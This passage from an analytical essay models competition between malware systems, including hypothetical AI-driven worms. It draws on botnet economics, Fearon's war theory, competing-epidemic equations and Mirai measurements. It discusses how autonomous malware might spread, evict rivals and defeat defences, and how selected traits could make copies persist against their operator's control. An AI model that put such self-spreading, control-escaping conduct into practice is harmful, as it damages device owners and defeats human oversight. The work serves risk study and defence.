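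Wixey writes that miners and ransomware have different objectives and so no reason to interfere with each other directly. This is true for the ransomware but less true for an incumbent miner, whose operator stands to lose all the income expected from the host, 100 days' worth in the example. Wixey himself notes that encryption can scramble a miner's configuration files and leave it inert. To prevent this, the miner would have to detect the ransomware before encryption began, or already have locked it out.

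Extortionists seldom seem to defend a victim against one another. Sophos' *Hive, LockBit and BlackCat Ransomware Gangs Consecutively Attack the Same Network* (2022) describes a case in which three ransomware groups attacked one network. The first two struck within two hours of each other and the third two weeks later, leaving some files encrypted three times. The FBI's *Two or More Ransomware Variants Impacting the Same Victims* (2023) warned that such repeat attacks were a trend, and Alston & Bird's *FBI Cautions Organizations on Dual Ransomware Attacks* adds that they often came within 48 hours of each other.

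Experts disagree about whether a second extortionist hurts the first. One commentator at Information Security Buzz expected victims to be less willing and less able to pay several full ransoms. In that case, the first attacker might start defending the network, and criminals who sell access to networks could charge more for exclusive access. John Shier, an adviser at Sophos, suggested that attackers may instead think extra pressure makes victims more likely to pay. In the cases, groups failed to keep each other out, perhaps because they don't mind sharing or had already done what they came to do.

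### Defending a host or finding another

An incumbent can try to infect a new host instead of evicting a rival. In the heavy-user example, eviction raises the host's expected value by about 27. Suppose attacking a free host also takes effort worth 5 and succeeds 44% of the time. The attempt is then worth 0.44 × 100 − 5 = 39. On these numbers, malware that can't do both at once gains more by spreading first and evicting later, as long as free hosts remain.

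Guan and colleagues stress that a worm running on stolen hardware costs its operator nothing extra per infection. So c includes no money, but it still includes time. While a copy is using the model to work out how to remove a rival, it isn't using the model to spread. Fixed malware doesn't face this choice because it can check for the rivals on its list in seconds.

Wright (2012), in *Territorial behavior and the economics of Botnets*, makes a similar argument based on the study of animal territories. Excluding rivals is worthwhile as long as the extra income outweighs the time and effort it takes. But time spent defending hosts leaves less for acquiring new ones, which limits a botnet's size. Valuable hosts attract more intruders and take more effort to defend. When new hosts become scarce, because rivals have taken them or owners have secured them, keeping existing ones becomes more worthwhile.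 The paper offers little data to test this argument and is useful here mainly for describing the trade-off.

An operator who can buy replacement hosts cheaply could have less reason to defend any one of them. *Business Model of a Botnet* (2018), which draws on four case studies, concludes that building a large botnet from scratch is very expensive but that acquiring an existing one costs little. Operators who can't buy have more reason to defend their hosts, since each one they lose is expensive to replace.

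A botnet gains little from removing later arrivals if they rarely compete for the same devices. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) looked for fights between Hajime and Mozi, two botnets made up of home and office devices such as routers and cameras. Over eight months, the researchers found only 611 possible takeovers, and that was probably an overcount, because a provider reassigning an internet address can look the same as one botnet replacing another. Most of the apparent overlap came from several devices sharing one address. The researchers concluded that the two botnets weren't competing for hosts. Hajime would therefore have gained almost nothing by adding code to evict Mozi. Variants of Mirai had fought hard over devices, and the researchers thought this was because they all guessed similar passwords, whereas Hajime and Mozi each had its own additional ways to infect devices.

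### Who pays to hunt a rival

Lockout protects income that the incumbent expects from a host it already holds, so the operator who pays for the lock gets the whole benefit. Suppose heavy rivals reach an open host every 20 days on average. With the earlier numbers, the host is worth about 42 if the incumbent tolerates them. If the incumbent locks the host at once, and this attracts as much attention as an eviction would, the host is worth about 77 before the cost of the lock.

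Wixey describes a miner, Jin, that shut down the vulnerable service it had entered through, presumably to stop others from following. He adds that this isn't all that common. One reason may be that closing the entry point can break something the owner uses, as happened with Adylkuzz.

Hunting a rival beyond one's own hosts is different because everyone else who competes with that rival also gains. Economists call this a free-rider problem, in which each party prefers to leave the work to others even though all would benefit. Suppose that destroying a rival's command servers costs 200 and is worth 1,000 to the remaining operators, shared in proportion to the hosts they hold. An operator with a tenth of the hosts would gain only 100, less than the cost, and should leave the rival alone. If ten operators each held a tenth, none would attack, even though the attack would bring them a combined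 net gain of 800. An operator with 40% of the hosts would gain 400 and could justify acting alone.

So small operators put less effort into removing rivals than would be best for them as a group, and a dominant operator has more reason to act. When Storm flooded Warezov's command servers in 2007, any business that Warezov lost could have gone to Bagle's operators, who sold to the same spammers and had put no effort into the attack.

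The free-rider problem is weaker when malware takes over the hosts it clears of a rival. PCPJack removes TeamPCP's tools from a server and installs itself there, so its operator keeps much of the benefit. This is closer to ordinary recruitment, except that the hosts are already infected. The problem is worst for attacks on a rival's command servers or author, because these weaken the rival everywhere but give the attacker no hosts.

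A very large botnet might also hinder rivals even if its operator doesn't seek them out. Wright applies the idea of a "superterritory", an area larger than its owner needs, which helps the owner by depriving competitors. An operator holding more than a million hosts would leave fewer for others and make those harder to acquire. But this helps only if the operator can still profit while maintaining so many hosts.

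### Striking before a rival improves

An incumbent might attack a rival that does little harm today because the rival's next version could do much more. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, worked out this reasoning for states. War uses up lives and resources on both sides, so there should always be some way to divide what is in dispute that both prefer to fighting. He asked why states sometimes fail to agree on one even when each knows exactly how strong the other is.

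His answer for preventive war is that a rising state can't bind itself to future restraint. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each period. The rising state's chance of winning a war is q₁ now and will be q₂, which is higher, from the next period on. Once it is stronger it will demand as much as the other will concede without fighting. It might gladly promise to ask for less, but no authority exists to enforce the promise. The declining state therefore compares a war now with, at best, one generous period followed by poor terms for good. It attacks if:

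d × q₂ − q₁ > K × (1 − d)²

Here K is the declining state's cost of fighting and d is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present. Roughly, it attacks when its coming decline is large compared with the cost of war. Fearon emphasises that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not expect to be attacked.

For malware on a shared host, d can be the chance that the host survives until tomorrow. The incumbent has a preventive motive to attack only if hosts last long enough. Suppose a host yields 1 a day and has a 1% chance of being lost each day, which makes it worth 100 in total. Fighting takes 5 off the incumbent's payoff, and an update tomorrow will raise the rival's chance of winning from 30% to 60%. Attacking today is worth 0.7 × 100 − 5, or 65. Waiting is worth at most about 36, which is 1 today plus what the incumbent could expect from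 fighting tomorrow at its reduced odds (0.4 × 100 − 5, or 35), so it should attack today. If it lost hosts at 20% a day, each would be worth only 5 in total, and the fight would never be worthwhile.

Fearon illustrates a related problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a fair gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is betrayed dies and can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to cause war between states by itself. Two programs with administrator rights on the same host are closer to the gunslingers than states are, since either may be able to delete the other at any moment. But whichever program strikes first has the advantage, and that may be the newcomer.

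A concession can also make the next demand harder to resist. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly from fear that Stalin would use them to press for more. A host with a graphics processor is somewhat similar, because a worm that gives one up loses planning capacity on all the devices that depend on it. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies preventive war, first strikes and disputes of this kind. In the malware versions, too, each side's strength can change abruptly and no promise made beforehand will hold.

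The analogy fails partly because Fearon's preventive war requires both sides to agree about how strong they are and how strong they will become. An incumbent may not know that a rival exists or when its next version is due. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligent AI, but states at least know who their competitors are. Fearon's other explanation for war fits hidden strength better. In that explanation, each side has reasons to conceal what it can do, and they fight because they misjudge each other. His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, in which Russia was confident of winning and Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even. Malware authors have similar reasons for secrecy, because a rival that knows a program's methods can prepare for them.

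Removing a rival may also bring only a temporary gain, because worms are easy to copy. Fearon assumes for simplicity that the winner of a war gets its way in every later period, but a worm that has lost a host can come back, and one surviving copy may be enough to restart its spread. A more serious problem for the preventive argument is that the rival's future strength may depend on an author who is writing the next version and whom the incumbent can't reach, as Netsky couldn't reach Mydoom's authors. Deleting today's copies does little to delay that version unless the rival needs its captured hosts to improve. A worm that runs its model on stolen processors might need them to plan, but its author could still obtain a better model elsewhere.

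States usually know where their territories meet, but two programs can occupy the same host. The host's owner may also wipe it tomorrow, so it is harder to say what either program would be conceding or defending. A stronger open-weight model is available to both operators, and if both adopt it, their relative strength may hardly change. The argument for preventive attack is strongest when the host is long-lived, the rival is visible and the incumbent can't match the rival's improvement. Otherwise, it gives little reason to attack a harmless program.

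### Whose incentive is it?

So far V has meant income to the operator. Eviction by malware that chooses its own actions could result from the operator's incentive, a goal given to the system, or a trait that spreads because systems with it survive.

An operator's incentive takes effect when someone expects evicting rivals to be profitable, or merely to cost little, and writes the feature or buys it. That person can consider all the operator's business, including income from rivals. Pau (2013), in *Botnet economics and devising defence schemes from attackers' own reward processes*, studied attacks on one internet casino and conjectured that attackers sometimes earn money by renting access to each other. An operator with a paying tenant would want to keep that tenant. The case is weak evidence, because the reported rent was about $50,000 for up to 24 hours, while the casino estimated that an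 intruder could take at most about $2,800 in that time.

The goal given to an autonomous malware system can lead it to evict rivals even if no operator asked it to. A program told to keep its model running might remove anything that slows the model down. Its goal may also leave out risks the operator cares about, such as the chance that a fight on one host will lead investigators to the rest of the botnet. The program would then evict rivals in cases where the operator, with the same information, would not.

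A trait can spread through selection without anyone intending it. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) argued on theoretical grounds in *Darwin Inside the Machines* that if malware could change its own behaviour, security software would act as natural selection, and the versions best able to survive would spread. Rival malware could exert the same kind of selection. For eviction to be a selected trait, copies must differ in how readily they evict rivals, pass that difference on, and leave more descendants because of it.

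Exact copying fails the first of these conditions, because the copies don't differ. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model that reproduces by copying its own file can't evolve. He then built small models that reproduce with errors. Each model writes out a program that trains its successor to write out the program too. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error in the others was fatal. After he added text that the program never runs, a harmless misspelling appeared, and all 20 of that mutant's offspring inherited it. Models can therefore inherit small changes, but only through a method of copying that takes far more computation than moving a file.

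Malware could vary without any change to its model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) started each run with 20 AI agents that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Successful agents passed on their prompts with changes, and the populations developed undesirable traits that the experiment did not directly reward. The Toronto worm's copies likewise shared one model, but some altered the code around it. If later copies inherit such changes, selection can favor some versions over others.

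Selection would favour whichever version of a program leaves more copies, and that wouldn't always be the one that evicts rivals. Malware that spies quietly would lose its host sooner if it evicted them, and would probably leave fewer copies. A feature can also spread without being useful. Lists of rivals spread from botnet to botnet because developers copied Mirai's code, and would have done so even if they did nothing useful. Testing whether eviction itself helps a program spread would require releasing evicting and non-evicting versions of the same program on an isolated network and counting their descendants.

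The difference between an operator's goal and a selected trait matters most when the operator wants the malware to stop. An operator has no incentive to remove rivals once the income ends, and one who still has control can change the malware's goal. A selected trait could persist against the operator's wishes. For example, old copies that evict every unfamiliar program would also evict the operator's new version, so they would outlast copies that let it in.

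## Does arriving first decide which malware wins?

An incumbent can benefit from evicting rivals from a host and still not end up with most hosts. Across a population, the outcome also depends on how fast each system spreads and how long it keeps the hosts it takes. Mathematicians have studied almost the same problem for competing diseases, rumours and products, and their results depend above all on whether a host can be lost or taken over after it is first captured. The growth, loss and takeover rates in the examples below are illustrative, not measured.

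### A head start when no host is ever lost

Suppose two malware systems each grow exponentially at a rate of 0.5 per day, so that an infected host infects another about every two days, and each permanently locks the other out of every host it infects. One starts ten days before the other. When the newcomer infects its first host, the incumbent already has e^(0.5 × 10), or about 148 hosts.

From then on both multiply at the same rate, so the ratio stays at 148 to 1. A shortage of free hosts slows both systems in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the ratio. When no free hosts remain, the incumbent has 148 of every 149, or over 99%. The newcomer gets less than 1% even though it starts well before the hosts run out, since in a population of a million the incumbent alone would need about four weeks to reach every host.

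The rate of 0.5 is invented but not absurd. The Toronto worm went from one copy to half of a 33-machine network in about five days, which works out at roughly 0.56 per day if the growth was steady. The other assumptions are stronger:

- Both systems can infect exactly the same hosts, and every infected host can reach every free one.
- Both spread equally fast.
- Neither ever loses a host, and no new hosts appear.
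- The locks keep out everything, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.
- Growth follows its average from the very first host.

*Competing first passage percolation on random regular graphs* (Antunović, Dekel and colleagues, 2011) proved a version of this result for large random networks in which every device has the same number of links. If both systems spread equally fast, they divide the free hosts roughly in proportion to their sizes when the newcomer starts. If their speeds differ, one of them usually takes nearly everything. Suppose each starts from one host and one spreads at 80% of the other's speed. In a population of N hosts, the slower system ends up with about N^0.8, up to a constant factor, or roughly 63,000 hosts in a million and 16 million in a billion.

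A head start can outweigh a difference in speed because the number of hosts is finite. In the example above, a newcomer growing by 0.6 per day instead of 0.5 would catch up after 50 days, but only if each system could hold some ten trillion hosts by then. A newcomer growing by 1.0 per day would catch up in ten days, at about 22,000 hosts each. To finish with half of a population of one million hosts, a newcomer would need to grow by about 0.8 per day, 60% faster than the incumbent.

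*Competing epidemics on complex networks* (Karrer and Newman, 2011) gives the general rule for two diseases that each leave people immune to both. If the slower disease starts with A cases against one, and its growth rate is a fraction β of the faster one's, the faster disease overtakes it only when the population n is much larger than A^(1/(1−β)). When β is 0.9 and A is 10, n must be far more than ten billion. Chance can also create a lead, because it can easily change an outbreak's size by a factor of two while only a handful of hosts are infected. In the paper's simulations on networks of up to a million nodes, the slower disease sometimes ended up dominant for this reason.

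The outcome also depends on whether every host can reach every other. Antunović and colleagues also studied a grid, where infection passes only between neighbours. They let the incumbent fill a fixed share of the grid and spread faster than the newcomer, which started from a single point. Both still ended up with a substantial share, because the newcomer infects the area around itself before the incumbent gets there. This could apply to malware that passes by radio between nearby devices. *Modeling, Analysis, and Mitigation of Dynamic Botnet Formation in Wireless IoT Networks* (Farooq and Zhu, 2019) models such malware using the locations of public Wi-Fi points in Manhattan. The grid result applies much less to malware that can reach any address on the internet.

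### Letting hosts come free again

Owners restart, clean and replace their devices, and the same weakness often lets malware back in. Two equations can describe a contest in which hosts keep coming free. Call the systems X and Y, and let x and y be the shares of all hosts that they hold. (The letters a and d have new meanings here.)

dx/dt = b₁·x·(1 − x − y) − d₁·x + a·x·y

dy/dt = b₂·y·(1 − x − y) − d₂·y − a·x·y

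The left-hand sides are the daily rates at which the two shares change. The right-hand sides show the three ways each system gains or loses hosts.

If X has infected a share x of the hosts and Y a share y, the share still free is 1 − x − y. X's spread rate, b₁, is the number of hosts that one host infected with X would infect per day if all the others were free. If only 30% are free, it infects 30% as many. Y's spread rate, b₂, is defined the same way.

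X loses a share d₁ of its hosts each day and Y loses a share d₂. These hosts become free again, and either system can infect them.

X and Y can compete only where they meet, so the number of takeovers depends on the product of their shares. The net rate a is what X takes from Y minus what Y takes from X. It is zero if neither evicts the other or both do so equally well, and negative if Y takes more than it loses.

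If X is alone, it grows until new infections balance losses. That happens when b₁ × (1 − x) = d₁, so X settles at a share of 1 − d₁/b₁ and leaves d₁/b₁ of the hosts free. The free share is one divided by X's reproduction number, b₁/d₁.

Now let Y arrive with very few hosts. It finds a free share of d₁/b₁ and an incumbent holding the rest, so each of its hosts multiplies at a daily rate of:

b₂ × d₁/b₁ − d₂ − a × (1 − d₁/b₁)

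If this is positive, the newcomer grows. If it is negative, the newcomer dwindles, however well it would have done on its own. When Y is the incumbent and X arrives late, X's growth rate is:

b₁ × d₂/b₂ − d₁ + a × (1 − d₂/b₂)

### Without takeovers, the order washes out

With a = 0, Y can invade only if b₂ × d₁/b₁ is greater than d₂, or equivalently, if b₂/d₂ is greater than b₁/d₁. These ratios are the reproduction numbers, so the newcomer needs the higher one and shrinks if it has the lower one.

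If b₁ = 1.0, d₁ = 0.3, b₂ = 0.5 and d₂ = 0.1, X spreads twice as fast as Y but loses hosts three times as fast, so X's reproduction number is 3.3 and Y's is 5. X alone settles at 70% of hosts and leaves 30% free. Y can sustain itself with only 20% free, so it initially grows at a rate of 0.05 per day. As Y grows, it uses up free hosts until only 20% remain, which is too few for X to replace its losses.

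This holds from any starting point, and not only when one system is rare. With a = 0, the free share affects both equations in the same way and cancels out of the following quantity, where ln is the natural logarithm:

(ln x)/b₁ − (ln y)/b₂

It changes at a constant daily rate of d₂/b₂ − d₁/b₁, which in the example is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so it falls without limit. Since neither share can exceed 1, this can happen only if x shrinks towards zero. X's head start sets the quantity's starting value, so it can delay X's decline but not prevent it.

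The delay could still matter a great deal to an operator. Growing by 0.05 per day, Y would take about six months to go from one host in a million to one in a hundred, and X's operator would collect most of the income in the meantime. Y could also die out by chance. A single copy of Y surrounded by X infects new hosts at a rate of 0.15 per day and is lost at a rate of 0.1 per day, so the probability that its line dies out is 0.1/0.15, or two in three. Y's operator might have to release it several times before it took hold.

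Prakash, Beutel and colleagues extended the result to any connected network in *Winner Takes All* (2012). When every device is linked to every other, their equations are the ones above with a = 0. On other networks, a virus's strength is its spread rate divided by its cure rate, multiplied by a number that measures how well the network supports spreading. They proved that if one virus is stronger and could survive alone, the only stable outcome is that it remains and the other disappears. They found the same outcome in simulations on a map of internet routing and a model of contacts among 1.6 million people in Portland.

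Prakash and colleagues open their paper with computer viruses that delete their competitors, but their model leaves out such deletion. In the model, a virus cannot enter a node while the other virus occupies it. They also assume "fair play", meaning that all nodes respond to a given virus in the same way. They cite Facebook as a real example, because it overtook Myspace in web searches despite Myspace's head start. That fits the theorem but hardly tests it, because both companies kept changing their products while they competed.

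If the two systems have equal reproduction numbers, the theorem does not determine a winner. If their spread and loss rates are also equal, the ratio between them stays where the head start put it, at 148 to 1 in the earlier example, even though hosts now constantly switch from one system to the other. In this model, then, a head start can last through reinfection only if the two systems are exactly equal, and any lasting advantage for the newcomer would eventually erase it.

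### When takeovers make the order decisive

In the same example, X takes hosts from Y faster than Y takes them back when a is positive. This could be enough for X to survive or invade. The growth rates below are for a newcomer that arrives after the other system is established.

| Net takeover rate a | Y arrives late | X arrives late | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.05 per day | −0.10 per day | Y wins in either order |
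| 0.10 | −0.02 per day | −0.02 per day | The incumbent wins |
| 0.15 | −0.055 per day | +0.02 per day | X wins in either order |

Only the middle row shows a true first-mover advantage, where reversing the order of arrival changes which of the two systems wins. This happens when a is between about 0.071 and 0.125. Below that range, X takes too few hosts to make up for its losses. Above it, X can invade a population that Y already holds.

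A one-hour lead may not be enough to win. When no hosts are infected yet, X grows at 0.7 per day and Y at only 0.4, so X fills the population first if they start together. If each starts from one host in a million and a = 0.1, Y needs a lead of about 15 days to win. The two balance when X holds 25% of hosts and Y holds 50%, but this balance is unstable, so a small shift either way eventually leaves only one of them.

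Under the model's two invasion conditions, arrival order matters only if X gains from takeovers, has a lower reproduction number than Y, and grows faster than Y when hosts are plentiful. If X gained from takeovers and also had the higher reproduction number, it would win whether it arrived early or late.

So being good at eviction isn't in itself a first-mover advantage. If the only difference between two systems is that X is better at evicting, X wins whichever arrives first. If they are equally good, a is zero and takeovers cancel out. The fourth link of the conjecture, that an incumbent can remove its rivals, therefore doesn't lead to the fifth unless something makes eviction easier for the system that is already established.

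Arriving first could decide the winner if larger systems have an advantage in fights. Suppose the larger system wins most fights because it can bring more processing power to each, so the net takeover rate is 0.1 × (x − y) instead of a constant. Suppose also that both systems have Y's spread and loss rates, so they differ only in release date. The incumbent then settles at 80% of hosts, and any newcomer shrinks at a rate of 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.064 per day, so the system released first wins.

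Research on competing ideas describes the same two patterns. *Dynamics of competing ideas in complex social systems* (2011) examined networks in which a few members have very many links. When each idea shut the other out of its neighbourhood, the two could never stably coexist. Either one steadily drove out the other, or the starting numbers decided the winner, an outcome called "founder control". But the effort of shutting out a competitor may make an idea spread less well. In the malware example, any effort X puts into taking hosts from Y could lower b₁ and make X lose the contest.

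The order can also matter without any takeovers, if the two systems spread along different routes. In *Competitive epidemic networks with multiple survival-of-the-fittest outcomes*, Ye, Anderson and colleagues (2021) modelled two viruses moving among many linked populations, with a separate set of links for each virus. An incumbent again repels a newcomer that can't replace itself on the remaining hosts. With separate routes, it is possible for each system to repel the other if it arrives first, because the hosts it leaves free may be in places where the other spreads poorly. This isn't possible in a single well-mixed population without takeovers.

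Ye and colleagues proved that for almost any set of links along which one virus spreads, there is a set for the other that lets either virus win, depending on how they start. In one example, they used commuting patterns among 107 Italian provinces for one virus and designed the other's links to produce this result. The work therefore shows that this can happen on large networks, but not how often it does. The possibility is worth taking seriously for malware because two systems that attack through different weaknesses have different routes.

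### When both survive

The winner-takes-all theorem assumes that one infection completely blocks another, but many hosts can carry two pieces of malware at once. Beutel and colleagues (2012) studied partial competition in *Interacting viruses in networks*, using the example of people who install both Firefox and Chrome. According to the review *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019), two competing infections can both persist over some range of conditions if each gives only partial protection against the other. The quiet spy of the previous section, which loses little by sharing a host, could therefore coexist for years with a stronger system.

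Takeovers can also let both systems survive if one is good at filling empty hosts and the other at seizing occupied ones. Suppose X has b₁ = 0.4 and d₁ = 0.1, Y has b₂ = 1.0 and d₂ = 0.2, and a = 0.05, so X spreads to empty hosts more slowly than Y. Each system grows when it is rare, and whichever arrives first, they settle with X on 62% of hosts, Y on 15% and the rest free. Y persists by infecting newly freed hosts, and X gets some of its hosts by taking them from Y.

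Some hosts may be open to only one of the systems. If X spreads better among home routers and Y among office servers, and little passes between the two groups, each can win its own group. Prakash and colleagues give this as one reason weaker products survive in real markets, along with weak links between parts of a network and contests between near-equals that take too long to finish. The 2019 review reports that two mutually exclusive infections can coexist when they spread over different sets of links, but have no range of coexistence when the links are identical. *May the Best Meme Win!* (2013) reports that when two viruses use different networks, the one whose network is better for spreading doesn't always end up with more hosts.

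When infection brings permanent immunity, Karrer and Newman's model allows two diseases to coexist only if the faster-growing one is less infectious per contact and makes up for it with a shorter cycle. The faster disease runs its course first, and the slower one can then spread among the people left over only if it is more likely to infect each contact. On a network whose links are placed at random, the faster disease's cycle must be at least twice as quick. Karrer and Newman suspect this combination is rare among real diseases, but it is easier to imagine among worms. One worm might try a single attack on each device and move on within seconds, while another takes hours per device but gets into many that the first couldn't.

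### Lasting locks, new devices and missed weaknesses

In the two equations, a host that one system loses is immediately open to both. Farooq and Zhu make a similar assumption about cleaned devices. They note that in practice a cleaned device may be less vulnerable than before, though never completely safe, and that an operator may change methods to make it vulnerable again.

A lock might outlast the malware that installed it. If it shuts out both systems, it helps the incumbent little, because X settles at a lower level and leaves the same 30% of all hosts free and open, which is enough for Y to invade. But suppose X can get back into hosts that its old locks close to Y. In the example with a = 0, Y needs 20% of hosts to be open to it, so it can no longer invade once more than a third of the free hosts carry such locks. X still can't invade a population that Y already holds. These locks therefore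 create a first-mover advantage without any takeovers, because only a system that has already been on a host can leave one there.

Newly sold devices help a latecomer only if they have a weakness that it can use and the incumbent can't. If two otherwise equal systems are searching for new devices, the one with 148 times as many infected hosts will find 148 times as many of them.

Replacing devices also removes infected ones, which hurts Y more than X. If owners of X's and Y's hosts replaced an extra 10% of them per day, the loss rates would rise to 0.4 and 0.2, and both reproduction numbers would fall to 2.5. With any more replacement, X would have the higher one. Frequent replacement therefore favours the system that spreads faster over the one that keeps its hosts longer. Replacing every device once in five years would add only about 0.05% per day, far too little to matter here, but widespread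 restarts that removed both systems could have the same effect as rapid replacement.

A newcomer may also find a way into hosts that the incumbent had tried to lock. In the equations, this lowers a. With a = 0.1, X as incumbent repels Y by a margin of only 0.02 per day, and Y would start to grow if its new attack cut a below 0.071. If Y captured more hosts from X than it lost, a would become negative and Y would grow even faster. A rival needs only one working weakness that the lock doesn't cover. The head-start calculation is the most vulnerable to this problem because it depends on perfect locks for every host.

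### What adaptive malware would change

No experiment has measured b, d or a for two rival AI-driven systems, so the direction of each change can only be inferred from what such systems can do.

Adaptive malware should be better at getting past locks. The Toronto worm already exploited newly published flaws and retried hosts that had resisted it, and either ability could defeat an incumbent's locks. This favours newcomers and makes the head-start calculation less applicable and the equations with takeovers more so. An incumbent can read the same advisories, but it has to close the flaws on every host it wants to keep.

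Better recognition of rivals would increase takeovers in both directions, so the outcome depends on the difference between the two systems. A newcomer will often have the better model because its author chose one later. Suppose X is the newcomer, a = 0, and X's newer model helps it stay on hosts longer. If that cut X's loss rate from 0.3 to below 0.2, its reproduction number would exceed Y's, and it would displace Y without evicting anything. An incumbent could avoid this disadvantage by updating every copy with each new open-weight release, but that is hard without central control.

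Some abilities would help the incumbent. A program that can do an administrator's work might repair a host so that the fix survives a restart, while keeping a way back in for itself. It might also direct spare processors across a large botnet at one contested machine, which a newcomer with ten hosts couldn't match. That would produce the size advantage described above, which is the purest form of first-mover advantage in these models. This advantage requires capacity that the incumbent isn't already using to spread. If a worm's demand for reasoning grows in step with its size, growth gives it no spare capacity.

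Adaptability would also reduce the number of hosts that only one system can infect. Older worms could coexist partly because each depended on particular weaknesses, whereas a system that works out its own attacks can enter many kinds of device. When systems compete for more of the same hosts, a single winner becomes more likely, but it is not necessarily the system that came first. The need for large graphics processors limits this overlap, since malware that must run its own model would still depend partly on different machines from malware that needs no model.

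### What the equations leave out

The equations treat all hosts as alike and equally reachable. Eshghi and colleagues note that nearly all models of malware epidemics make a similar assumption to keep the mathematics manageable. But an office network may route all its traffic through one machine. Antunović and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one system occupies every node surrounding its rival's territory. The surrounded system can't expand, even if it is nearly as large.

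Increasing the spread rate b also tends to raise the loss rate d, because faster spreading creates more traffic and defenders notice it sooner. Eshghi and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges. Its designers worried that it had spread too little, so they released a version that spread faster at greater risk of discovery. It later escaped its target area, and defenders found it. A system that speeds up to catch an incumbent may therefore lower its own reproduction number.

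Hosts also go offline. Dagon, Zou and Lee (2006), in *Modeling Botnet Propagation Using Time Zones*, observed about 50 botnets over six months, including one with more than 350,000 machines, and found that activity rose and fell with the time of day in each region. A model that included this cycle fit the data better than the standard model. It also implied that a later release could overtake an earlier one if more machines were switched on when it spread. Because this effect works over hours, it could reverse a lead of half a day but would do little to a lead of ten days.

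Time offline also has a lasting effect on the reproduction number. In the model by Dagon and colleagues, both the infected machine and its target must be online for the malware to spread, but only the infected machine must be online for its owner to remove the malware. If half of all machines are online at any time, the rate of spread falls to a quarter and the rate of removal falls to a half, so the reproduction number halves. Malware on always-on servers would therefore have an advantage over malware on home computers, which would be missed if the reproduction number were calculated as though every machine were always online.

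The equations hold b and d fixed, but owners react to infection. In *Mean-field-game model for Botnet defense in Cyber-security*, Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan (2018) model computer owners who each weigh the price of protection against the expected cost of infection. Their choice depends on how many other computers are infected, and the number of possible stable outcomes can change abruptly as conditions change. An incumbent that spread widely could therefore prompt owners to buy protection. That protection might also shut out the newcomer, or it might stop only malware its makers already know about, leaving the newcomer without competition.

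Finally, the equations describe shares of a population, which can shrink indefinitely without reaching zero, but real malware consists of whole copies and can die out. A system losing by 0.02 per day halves about every 35 days, so one that began with a thousand hosts would be down to its last copy in roughly a year. If that copy survived on a forgotten machine until a large cleanup hit the incumbent, the contest could start again with the former loser in the lead.

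## Have contests between botnets left one lasting winner?

In the models, the value of arriving first depends on how often hosts become free and who gets them next. Researchers have measured both for one large class of hosts: home routers, security cameras, video recorders and television boxes. These devices are usually left on and seldom updated, and several operators compete for them. Records of these contests now cover ten years.

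### Mirai and its copies, 2016

Mirai began on 1 August 2016 with a scan from a single rented server. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) reconstructs what followed. Its main source was a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that receives little except stray traffic and scans for new victims. Mirai's scans had a recognizable pattern, so the researchers could count how many devices were scanning at the start of each hour.

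Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The number of infected devices levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September, peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, and fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017. These totals cover every version of Mirai, including the many that other operators ran after the source code became public on 30 September.

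Antonakakis and colleagues distinguished the operators by taking the addresses of command servers from malware samples and grouping the servers that shared infrastructure. They found 33 groups, then counted how often devices at one large American internet provider looked up each group's servers. The original botnet led in late September and early October, but two newer groups had overtaken it by mid-October. One of these later had the highest daily count of any group, 61,440 lookups, compared with 58,335 for the original botnet at its peak.

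The original Mirai had most of the advantages an incumbent needs under the conjecture. It had a two-month lead, closed the entry points it had used, and stopped competing programs. If those entry points had stayed closed, latecomers would have found almost nothing left to infect. But restarting a device removed Mirai and reopened them, and copies of Mirai were searching for the same devices with much the same tools. Mirai's methods for removing rivals also soon became available to others. The researchers first saw aggressive removal of rivals in a sample from 29 September, one day before the code became public.

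The evidence for this change of leader is limited. Lookups at one provider give only a rough estimate of size, and separate servers don't prove separate operators, so the people behind the original botnet may also have run one of its successors. But at least some of the groups were hostile to each other, since Mirai floods targeted 47 of the 484 command-server addresses.

Improving the malware didn't reliably bring success either. One group added passwords to its list very quickly but ranked 19th of 33, and the group with the highest count showed no sign of having changed its malware.

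Rivals also don't explain the largest rise and fall in infections. The November peak came from a variant with a new way into home routers, and infections fell after Deutsche Telekom repaired its customers' devices. Much of the longer decline took place in a few networks. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5% between September and February, which suggests the company had acted against the malware.

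### Thirty-nine strains on the same devices, 2018

The most detailed measurements of the contest come from early 2018. In *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* (2020), Griffioen and Christian Doerr used 7,500 decoy devices and 300 million break-in attempts to study which strains of Mirai held which devices. Griffioen's doctoral thesis, *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022), gives a full account of the work.

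The decoys ran for six weeks in eight networks belonging to home internet providers, a cloud company and a business. The researchers identified each strain by a name its author had put in the code. Mirai also generated random numbers badly, so they could calculate when each infection had started. When a device stopped searching for victims, they inferred that it had restarted or that its owner had secured it. They could therefore follow a device as it passed from one strain to another.

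Researchers identified 39 strains on 203,920 devices. The largest, MIORI, appeared on 75,249 of them, or 37%. Malware still using the name MIRAI appeared on 31%, and JOSHO on 12%. A device held by several strains in turn counts once for each, so these percentages overlap. Mirai and its descendants together accounted for 87% of the addresses trying to break in by this route, so one family of code was dominant even though control of the devices was divided among strains.

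About 88.5% of new infections were on devices that malware had exploited before, so a strain could grow mainly by infecting devices that other strains had once held. Even so, only about 28,000 devices passed from one strain to another during the study, while about 175,000 carried the same strain throughout.

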